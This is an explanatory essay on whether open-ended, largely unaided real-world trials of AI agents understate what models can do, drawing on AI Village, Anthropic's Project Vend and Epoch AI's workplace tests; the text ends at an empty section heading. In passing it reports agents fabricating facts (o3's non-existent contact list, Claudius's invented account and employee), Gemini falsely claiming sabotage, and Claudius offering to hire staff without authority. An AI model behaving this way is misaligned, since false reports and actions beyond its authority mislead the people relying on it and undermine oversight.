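# Are open-ended real-world tests of AI agents unfair to the models, given what a motivated human user could achieve with them?

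## What are these evaluations, and why are they called unfair?

In an open-world evaluation, an AI agent works for days or weeks on a messy real-world task, such as running a shop or raising money for charity, and people judge it mainly by reading the record of what it did. In the summer of 2025, the organisers of one such test gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, the task of selling T-shirts online. The agent spent about two weeks reporting that its computer was broken and published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". When staff stepped in, a human administrator found that same day that the agent had been clicking on the wrong things.

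The test was AI Village, in which the group AI Digest gives several agents a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, and lets the public watch. Gemini described the episode in AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, with corrections from the human editors. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* lists it among the models' characteristic failures. Someone who wanted the T-shirts sold would probably have looked at the screen on the first afternoon and told the agent where to click. People who call such tests unfair object that the testers remove the person who would normally be there to help, then report what the agent does alone as the model's ability.

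### Models, agents and scaffolds

In this field, a model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces text. By itself it can't open a browser or remember earlier sessions. To do those things it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop, so that each output becomes an action and the result of the action becomes the next input. A model and its scaffold together make an agent. People often call the whole agent "the model", but the difference matters here because a failure can come from either part. Both contributed to Gemini's troubles. AI Digest's editors attribute most of the "bugs" to the agent's own misclicks and wrongly filled fields, but they confirm that the scaffold around its terminal, the window for typed commands, was faulty at one point.

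A production model is the version customers get, with its ordinary safeguards, rather than an internal or specially adapted one. The complaint depends on testers using a production model, because if tester and customer have the same model, any difference in their results must come from what surrounds the model or from luck.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. Under-elicitation is when a test result falls below what the model could have done with reasonable effort by the tester. METR (2024), a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, recommended in its guidelines that testers run the best-performing combination of model and scaffold available, then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" bottlenecks, which somebody could easily fix, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. METR doesn't count spurious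 bottlenecks as real limits on capability. The charge of unfairness is that testers leave spurious bottlenecks in place and score them as real.

Most elicitation happens before the run starts. An intervention is any human action during a run that changes what the agent can do or does next. Restarting a crashed program and telling the agent what to sell are both interventions, though the second gives the agent more help. In an unaided trial, people set the task and the equipment, then give no help with the substance of the work. In an assisted trial, a person may prompt, correct or redirect the agent, or take over parts of the work.

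### What makes an evaluation open-world

The name and the usual definition come from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They place a test by asking about five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent act among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment built for the test?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another, or only minutes or hours?
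- Number of tasks: is there one task, or a handful that people can inspect closely, or a large suite?
- Human intervention: may people step in when the agent meets an obstacle incidental to the ability under test, or do they only set up the environment?
- Method of evaluation: do the testers mainly read the agent's logs in depth, or do they report one average over many runs?

Whether a test qualifies depends on the overall pattern of answers rather than any single one. Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream in which a model from the AI company Anthropic played the video game Pokémon Red, qualifies even though it ran in a sandbox. Not every real-world use of an agent is an evaluation. Anthropic used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser, but mainly to get the holes fixed, and Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project only if somebody documents the agent's role systematically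 and in public. The unfairness complaint more or less starts from the difference between wanting the job done and wanting to see how the agent does.

Human intervention is the dimension that bears most on fairness, and the definition allows people to help at the open-world end of the scale. The complaint of unfairness therefore applies only to tests whose organisers chose not to intervene. A table in the survey by Kapoor and colleagues lists the human role as "setup-only" in five of the ten evaluations.

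Even those labels should be read with some care. AI Village is one of the five, yet Tekofsky reports that members of the public talked with the agents throughout the spring of 2025, and that staff later stepped in when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they couldn't solve. Claude Plays Pokémon is another, though Kapoor and colleagues describe it elsewhere in the same paper as a task with human intervention.

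The definition permits help with incidental obstacles, which are barriers unrelated to the ability under test, such as a crashed program or a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots). Whether a barrier is incidental depends on the construct, meaning the ability or quality the tester wants to measure. If the construct is business ability, Gemini's misclicks are incidental, and a fair tester would have fixed the problem on the first day. But the misclicks are part of the result if the tester wants to measure how well a model gets things done on an ordinary computer. Tekofsky leans toward this second reading, since she describes the Village as a test of agents working through a graphical interface, and she acknowledges that this was a weak point for models from early 2025. Much of the disagreement over fairness seems to come from people judging the same run with different constructs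 in mind.

### Why evaluators wanted them

The older way to test a model is a benchmark, a large set of tasks with automatic grading and a single overall score. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks sometimes overstate and sometimes understate what a model can do.

Benchmarks can overstate ability because a task precise enough for a machine to grade is also precise enough to train on. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks much like those in benchmarks, and some software platforms are now used for both testing and training. Test questions also leak into training data. And benchmarks leave out the vague requests and surprises of real work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports an example of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 38% (plus or minus 19 points) of a set of software problems, according to tests written by the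 projects' maintainers. When METR staff reviewed a subset of the work by hand, none of it was ready to add to the project as it stood. The core function was often right, but the documentation was missing or the code was brittle and hard to maintain.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do the task may run into a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often it may contact a website, or one awkward button, and score zero, just like an agent that had no idea what to do. Scores on web browsing tests, for instance, vary with how often the agents meet CAPTCHAs. Large experiments are also too expensive to repeat many times. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have its agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and nobody repeats an experiment of that size hundreds of times to get an average. Benchmark designers therefore keep tasks short and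 budgets low, which rules out the efforts where a model might do something new.

A buyer can use an average over many tasks to judge roughly what to expect from a model. But policymakers who want early warning need to know the best it can do under favourable conditions, because results that are expensive and fiddly to get this year may soon be cheap and common. Evaluators call that best result the upper bound. A successful run shows only that the upper bound is at least that high, and a failed run is much weaker evidence, since a better prompt or a second attempt might have worked.

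Meanwhile, models have been nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", and Kapoor and colleagues quote this as a sign that testing has to become more open-ended. They concede that a test run only once or twice can't rank models against each other, that outsiders can hardly repeat it, and that when people have helped, it is hard to tell what the agent did itself.

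So these evaluations are justified partly as a way to find the best a model can do, and advocates say that human help with incidental obstacles helps to show this. An organiser who gives no help, perhaps for good reasons, loses some of that benefit, and the objection is about this loss.

### The objection

People raise this objection mostly in passing, when discussing AI Village, Claude Plays Pokémon and similar trials. It seems to have no canonical statement, so the version below is a reconstruction from several debates.

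1. The agent failed at points where a person who wanted the task done would have stepped in.
2. The help it needed there was small.
3. Motivated users do give such help, and it works.
4. Readers take the result as a statement of what the model can do.

Therefore the result understates the model.

People who run these trials have conceded parts of this. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, and Anthropic judged that many of the agent's mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, meaning "more careful prompts, easier-to-use business tools". Anthropic gave the same diagnosis in its report on the second phase, and added tools such as software for keeping track of customers. Tekofsky also allows that the Village's all-purpose scaffold may not bring out all that the models could do in a particular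 field. But building a tool beforehand is different from pointing out the right button during the task, and it isn't obvious that it counts as small help.

Gemini's T-shirt shop only partly supports the unfairness argument. The agent was stuck, a user would have noticed, and a person diagnosed the problem without much effort once they looked. But according to AI Digest, Gemini had already emailed the project's helpdesk and ignored the reply, so it didn't use the help it was offered before the rescue. The other agents in the contest worked under the same general conditions, and one of them, Claude Opus 4, made $126 in profit to Gemini's $22, so whatever effect the scaffold and the lack of a helper had, it was not the same for every model.

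The earlier fix didn't last, either. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) records that by June 2026 the same agent had spent weeks claiming that an adversary had sabotaged its computer, and that the organisers asked the other agents to help it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how they persuaded it otherwise in nine minutes. A week later the correction was still in its memory and it had resumed its assigned goals, but it was no better at them than before and now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. A small amount of help had corrected the false belief but not the underlying weakness. This is weak evidence about human help in general, because the helpers were other agents and they helped only one instance of an old model, which had been running for more than 1,400 hours. It does show that whether help is small and whether it works are separate questions, and the objection needs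 the help to be both small and effective.

The charge of unfairness also depends on help working for motivated users in general, which a single anecdote can't show. Researchers often measure something related called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Uplift can be large even when the agent would fail alone, and it can be near zero when the agent does quite well, because the person was already good at the task. So we can't judge an unaided trial directly from a finding about uplift.

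The last premise concerns readers and headlines. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The essay announcing the study is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which mentions neither the scaffold nor the absence of a human colleague. Its text is more careful, describing the findings as tentative and improvements to the scaffold as still to be tried. Tekofsky likewise describes events in the Village as existence proofs and warns against treating them as controlled measurements. Some of the unfairness may therefore lie in what people conclude from a trial, which a differently worded title could partly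 correct.

A bolder version of the objection, based on competition, is that if a production model could do something on its own, some enterprising person would already have done it with the same model, by prompting more bluntly, stepping in more often and doing by hand whatever the model is bad at. An agent that opens a T-shirt shop, for example, competes with sellers who use the same model and can also do some of the work themselves. The objection seems right about profits in a crowded market. It is less convincing about ability, because a shopkeeper can do every step correctly and still lose to better-equipped rivals. It also has little force for a newly released model or for tasks that nobody had a reason to try.

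Defenders of unaided trials answer that the trials are meant to test how well a model works without help. Others point out that models in some trials already get more help than the headlines suggest, so the published results may make those models look more capable than they are.

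## What does a trial without human help measure?

"The model can't run a shop" is an incomplete statement. Somebody chose a scaffold for the test, set a budget of money, time and computing, and decided how much people would help, and under other choices the same model might have made a profit. For a given task and standard of success, the chance that a run succeeds depends on at least four things:

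S(model, scaffold, budget, help)

"Help" stands for all the interventions during the run, including who makes them and how skilled that person is. If the task has no point at which it is complete, as when an agent has to earn as much as it can, S can stand for the expected result instead of a probability. Either way, "what the model can do" has no definite value until the tester fixes the other three entries.

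The complaint of unfairness is mostly about the last entry, and three settings of it matter most:

- Unaided success is S with no help.
- Best assisted success is the highest S that a skilled helper can reach within a stated limit on help.
- Typical-user success is the average of S over the people who actually use the model, each giving whatever help they happen to give.

Best assisted success needs the limit because a competent helper could otherwise do the whole job by hand. Even with a limit, an assisted result means little until somebody compares it with what the same person achieves without the model. The difference is the uplift. Best assisted success can't fall below unaided success, since a good helper can choose not to intervene, but typical-user success can, because a user may misdirect a run that was going well.

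### Which question needs which quantity

An employer who wants to replace a worker with an AI agent should test it with as much help as a worker in that job would get, which is little but not none. A new shop assistant asks the manager where the invoices go, and nobody counts that as a failure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. The car has to pass tests on its own, but once it is in service, people monitor the fleet and drivers are expected to take over when the system reaches its limits.

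Autonomous risk is the danger that an agent does serious harm with nobody directing it. Unaided success is again the relevant measure, because people who want to stop an agent won't correct its mistakes. But the scaffold and budget should be generous, because the concern is what an agent might manage in favourable conditions. An unaided trial with a poor scaffold can therefore make autonomous risk look smaller than it is, even though the trial is right to exclude human help.

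For misuse by a capable person, the relevant measure is how much more that person could achieve with the AI's help, at best, than alone. Kulveit and colleagues describe tests for misuse, such as whether an AI can help design a biological weapon, as "in essence, evaluations of a human-AI team", and warn that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

A product's usefulness depends on how well typical users do with it compared with how well the same users do without it. A model that does better alone isn't always the better product. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict a highly complex model.

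### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error makes the run fail. Without help, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a person repairs four errors in five, uncorrected errors occur in only 0.4% of steps, and the probability of success rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%. If the person notices and repairs only one error in five, it is 0.984⁵⁰, or about 45%.

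*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest task that an agent of this kind can finish with probability s as about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the agent's accuracy on each step. The last column of the table applies this formula with s at 50%.

| Helper | Success over 50 steps | Average repairs per run | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
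| None | 36% | 0 | about 34 steps |
| Repairs 1 error in 5 | 45% | 0.14 | about 43 steps |
| Repairs 4 errors in 5 | 82% | 0.73 | about 173 steps |

The careful helper more than doubles the success rate while making fewer than one repair per run on average. On these assumptions, a little help can change the result a great deal, as the objection claims. But the number of repairs understates the helper's effort, because the helper had to check all 50 steps to find the one that needed fixing. A log of interventions would show a single correction and omit the hours of watching. Controlled trials can measure how often real users notice an agent's errors.

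The example also shows how little a failed run proves, since an agent with a 36% chance of success fails three runs in a row about a quarter of the time. Kapoor and colleagues note that when the chance of success is low, a single success gives little idea of how a typical attempt would go.

### Where the example breaks down

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that a person can repair any error they notice before it does damage.

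The first two assumptions have some support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' success on tasks with the time people needed for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits those results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, a person who caught those mistakes would have helped a lot.

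The assumption of a constant risk of failure hasn't held up well, though. It implies that the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. In 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord changed his mind and concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

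Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves can't support this conclusion either. Suppose some tasks carry more risk of failure per minute than others, but the risk within each task stays constant. Among long tasks, the successes will come mostly from the less risky ones, so the risk will seem to fall with length even though it doesn't fall within any task. To separate the two explanations, evaluators need several runs of the same task. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some of this agreement may come from shared infrastructure, but the result still suggests that many failures aren't just bad luck, and that some tasks contain something a given agent reliably can't do. A helper could still rescue such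 a run, but only by supplying a skill the agent lacks, not just by catching a slip.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy more directly. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, the models could fail only in carrying it out. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. For models like these, an early repair helps more than in the 50-step example, because it also prevents some later mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show this effect, so it may matter less for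 newer agents.

Other results also suggest that a constant error rate is a rough rule with many exceptions. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), it gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, performance dropped off at a threshold, and strong models stayed nearly perfect until they reached it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and reports that runs tend to either end well or derail completely.

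The third assumption fails whenever an agent does something nobody can undo, such as sending a customer the wrong price or spending the budget on bad stock. It also fails when an error shows up late. If a mistake at step 8 only becomes visible at step 45, the helper has to find it and then redo most of the task.

The most serious problem is bad judgment. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). The 50-step example involves only execution. Suppose instead that the agent picks a workable plan in 60% of runs and then gets each step right 99% of the time. Unaided success is 0.6 × 0.99⁵⁰, which is again about 36%. But the careful helper, who still repairs four slips in five and never questions the plan, raises success to only about 54%. If the agent picks a workable plan 36% of the time and then executes it perfectly,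 this helper adds nothing.

An agent that succeeds 36% of the time unaided might therefore gain 46 percentage points from help, or 18, or none. To find out which, an evaluator has to check the logs for whether the runs failed through slips or bad plans, or repeat the trial with a helper. The agents' lack of progress on the research questions set by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues looks more like a planning failure, since the engineering didn't hold them back. A person could have helped by proposing a better line of research, but then much of the research would have been the person's.

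### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced computer scientists to the vocabulary that social scientists have long used for this kind of problem. Many things that people want to measure, such as a teacher's effectiveness, are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, such as pupils' test scores, using a rule called an operationalization, which always rests on assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful measures of the construct.

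Reliability is a separate question of whether similar inputs give similar results. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness and 96 the following year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Evaluators who run an open-world trial only once cannot tell whether it is any more reliable than that measure.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss an example from American health care that resembles the dispute over unaided trials. Health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, and used predicted costs as a stand-in for need. But a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as health. Patients with worse access had cost less in the past than others with similar needs, so the system ranked them as less needy. An agent's result similarly depends on both its ability and its access to help. A reader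 who takes an unaided result as a measure of what people can achieve with the model makes the same mistake as the health systems. But if the tester set out to measure the ability to work alone, the lack of help is part of the test.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, three of which are useful here. Content validity concerns whether a measurement covers everything in the construct and nothing else. Discriminant validity concerns whether it unintentionally captures other constructs, as the profit from Gemini's T-shirt shop does if it partly reflects how accurately the agent clicks. Predictive validity concerns whether it predicts related things outside the test, such as how the agent would do in next month's shop. Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so nobody can permanently certify a trial as valid.

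So a trial can be unfair only as evidence for a particular claim. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find login credentials that the team had already given it. They call this a problem of memory management and "not a capability gap", since the agent recovered by itself once prompted. That is reasonable if the claim is that agents know how to publish an app, but losing the credentials is direct evidence against the claim that a person can leave the agent alone for ten days.

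If a trial measures unaided success accurately but someone presents the result as the limit of what people can do with the model, only the claim needs rewording. But if the trial measured unaided success badly, for example because the organisers' software was broken, the organisers have to fix the set-up and run it again.

Mismatches of this kind seem to be common. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation. It also cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that agent tests systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

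### Testing the person and the model together

If most people stay involved in the work when they use models, evaluators could test people and models together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly. They expect such tests to steer developers toward systems that assist people instead of replacing them. They also argue that joint tests can measure qualities like helpfulness directly and can be more realistic than current tests.

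The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, says such a test has to specify who the human is, what training they may have, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how the result will be scored. It writes the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. f(K, 0) is the performance of the AI alone, f(0, L) is that of the person alone, and the slope of f with respect to L is the gain from one more minute of human attention. This is much the same function as S with the model and scaffold held fixed. If evaluators estimated f at several values of L, readers could look up the result for the amount of help that matched their own situation, and nobody would have to argue about whether zero was the fair amount.

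The usual reply is that a test with human help also measures the helper. In the 50-step example, both helpers might watch for the same number of minutes, but one brings the agent to 82% and the other to 45%, a difference due entirely to the helpers. A company could make its model look better by recruiting more capable helpers, and two laboratories with different helpers might rank the same models in opposite orders.

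Kulveit and colleagues, who also want more testing of human-AI teams, accept much of this. They call people's skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable, and say that finding ways to measure it is a good place to start. There is some evidence that this skill matters. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, experts who analysed the logs found that the best performers had worked through possible solutions with the AI instead of just handing it the work. This is only a correlation, and strong programmers may simply be better at both coding and working with AI.

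Evaluators can address part of the problem by having the same person work with and without the model, using larger samples, and reporting who took part. Kulveit and colleagues sketch an experiment on real software issues with four conditions: a person alone, the AI alone, the two working together, and the two taking turns. The first condition measures how good the participants are at the work itself but not how well they supervise an agent, which may be a different skill, so some confounding would remain.

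They still recommend tests of the AI alone for cheap and fast screening, followed by tests with simulated users, and then with real participants for systems close to release. Simulated users are quicker to work with than real people, but they probably show too little of real people's fatigue, bias and variety.

Real participants are especially expensive in open-world evaluations. To average out differences between helpers in a shop that runs for a month, evaluators would need to recruit many shopkeepers and run the shop once with each. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its centaur evaluations as still in preparation. Unaided trials avoid the expense of participants, and no help is the easiest level of help for other testers to reproduce.

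## What happened when agents were left to run on their own?

Field trials of AI agents, including AI Village, rarely exclude human help entirely. Customers of Anthropic's shop gave the agent business advice, and the staff of both projects stepped in when things went badly wrong. The results therefore don't show purely autonomous behavior, but we can use them to look at whether human help worked.

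### Raising money in AI Village

Between April and December 2025, AI Digest set 16 goals for 19 models, and the agents spent between 20 and 80 hours on each goal. According to Tekofsky, the project began with four agents running for two hours a day while the public chatted with them. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, most of it through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then brought 23 people to a San Francisco park for a performance of a story the agents had written.

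The organisers closed the chat to humans partway through the next goal, the contest to sell T-shirts and other merchandise. The agents then recruited 39 people for an experiment of their own design, and one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. Tekofsky calls these later achievements almost fully autonomous, though the Village's viewers were often the audience and the customers. The agents could evidently get things done without advice from the public, but not always well. Their experiment, for example, had no control condition, which anyone with basic training in research would have pointed out before recruitment began.

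In 2026 the organisers repeated the fundraiser with much stronger models, for a similar number of hours, in a chat that only agents could use. The agents raised $510.

The drop of about $1,500 may reflect lost donors as well as lost help, because the people in the 2025 chat were also potential donors. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes most of the drop to a smaller and less excited audience, since people watching the agents had been the main source of donations the year before. The audience was weaker partly because the chat was closed, so nobody could chime in or help the agents, and partly because agents had become ordinary, which made a fundraiser run by AI less of a novelty. To measure the effect of help, the organisers would have had to run the same models at the same time before similar audiences, with advice for only one group. Some visitors in 2025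 also diverted the agents into making arcade games, watching cat videos or teaching maths in Spanish.

One failure of the 2026 fundraiser was that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had spent the previous week on social platforms built for agents, and they carried on there. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An attentive user would probably have stepped in on the first day and told the agents to reach out to humans instead. That might not have raised much, because GPT-5.4 did try Twitter and ended up with barely ten followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds in 2025.

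An open chat didn't guarantee an attentive user either. While the agents were planning their event in the park, OpenAI's o3 announced that it had a contact list of 93 people. No such list existed, but the other agents believed it did, and they wasted more than eight hours on it, which is at least four days of the project at two hours a day. The public could write to the agents throughout this period, but spectators had no particular reason to ask to see the list, as somebody responsible for the event presumably would have.

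Tekofsky gives this episode as an example of agents interfering with each other, one of several reasons for caution about the results. A strong model may look worse in the Village than it would alone, because weaker ones mislead it. In the few experiments where the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group, so the extra agents seem to have added little on balance. Each model also has only one instance with one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded repeated "system errors" in its notes during the merchandise contest and so came to expect more of them, which a fresh copy might not have done. The graphical interface is another reason for caution, since an agent that can send email through a direct software connection may struggle to do it by clicking through Gmail.

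Most of the staff's interventions protected people outside the project and did little to bring the agents closer to their goals, so they differed from the help that the unfairness objection is about. During the experiment, the staff stopped the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and about approval by an ethics board. They also told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Any fair-minded tester would have had to take these steps. The exception was the removal of o3 from the Village after it had made false claims for months.

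Over the nine months, the failures that any onlooker could have fixed became rarer without human help. The spring models invented contacts, gave up, or dropped the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. The following winter's models mostly stayed on task, and GPT-5.2, unlike o3, did not wander off or imagine that it had a phone or a budget. According to Tekofsky, the agents still often became less effective once they had done the most obvious things. It is much harder for a person to tell an agent what to do at that point than to show it which button to click.

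### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent, nicknamed Claudius, more responsibility and more helpful tools than the Village agents had. Claudius ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices, ordered supplies and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

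An owner who read the messages once a day would have prevented several of the losses. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which began as a joke and became an office craze, without checking what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

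Claudius also kept making some mistakes after customers pointed them out. One customer told it that nobody would buy Coke Zero for $3 when the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free, but Claudius carried on as before. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius praised the question and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

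People did step in with good advice, but it didn't work. An owner could have done things a customer couldn't, such as taking away Claudius's power to issue discounts. Customers had talked Claudius into those discounts over the same channel that carried the good advice, so a model more obedient to human suggestions might well have lost money faster.

Anthropic traced the discounts to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, and expected firmer prompts and a routine for reflecting on the business to reduce them. It also wanted better search tools, and described learning and memory as substantial challenges. Anthropic had no such diagnosis for the strangest episode, which began at the end of March 2025 when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, Claudius said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.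 Employees noticed at once and told it this was impossible. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after working out that the date was April 1 and inventing a meeting in which somebody had explained the episode as a prank. Employees were present and attentive throughout, but this made no obvious difference.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs made many changes at once. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius the customer-tracking software, a browser for comparing suppliers, a constant view of what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. They added two more agents, a merchandise maker and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this phase, shows that weeks with a negative profit margin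 largely disappeared while the business grew to include machines in New York and London.

One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before promising customers anything. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic. The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less successful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

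The improvement supports part of the complaint of unfairness. Anyone who concluded from the first phase that Claude models couldn't run a small shop would have been wrong within months. The improvement doesn't show how much human help would have achieved, because the model, the tools and the prompts all changed together, and customers had begun to tire of repeatedly asking Claudius for bargains.

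The agents also had human help in the second phase. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", and carrying boxes was only part of it. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, and a colleague had to tell it that it had no authority to employ anyone and that its offer was below California's minimum wage. A vote on the chief executive's name ended with an employee called Mihir becoming chief executive himself, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to the agent. Without these corrections, the second phase would have looked worse.

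### A researcher tries to hand over his own work

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was closer to the motivated user in this objection than the shop's pranksters were. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), he took three tasks from his workplace and spent between 30 and 60 minutes on each, trying to get agents to do it well enough that he would use the result. He also estimated when they would succeed on a first try.

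| Task | What the agent produced | Ho's date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about a forecasting survey | A readable draft with so many errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article into two publishing systems | The main text in one system, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

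The article is the most useful of the three here because Ho acted as the motivated user the objection describes. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it omitted some of the survey's questions. Ho thought it a bit unfair to judge the model on a first attempt, since his own drafts get plenty of comments from colleagues. So he gave it two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, each a sentence or two long. Claude added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared and the prose was still stilted and often inaccurate. Ho decided he would be better off writing the piece from scratch.

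Forty comments from an expert is more than the small amount of help described in the objection, and it wasn't enough. This was only one article and one editor, though, and Ho says he could have done a lot more to improve the results and that some people are better than he is at getting work out of these systems. He wanted to test the models as he used them, within the limits of his working day, which is arguably the right standard if the question is about motivated users with jobs.

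The agents also failed to publish the article properly, a job that takes Ho about two hours, most of it tedious. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text out of Google Docs, and on a second try it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. Ho reasonably switched to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, which copied the main text into the newsletter service Substack but omitted some footnotes and made up the rest. A person could easily have finished the job from there, but only by doing the fiddly part by hand. While Atlas was working, its cursor moved over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. Nothing was sent, but Ho was watching closely and could have stepped in.

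These results are old for this field, and Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of points earned on a grading sheet, not the share of tasks finished. Asked whether AI could take over the organisation's work, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) answered "not yet". In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

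We can't infer a rate of progress from Ho's three failures and the 65% score, because both the tasks and the scoring changed. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements could be nearly finished or, like Ho's article, easier to replace than to repair, and we can't tell which from the average score.

### Freelance projects

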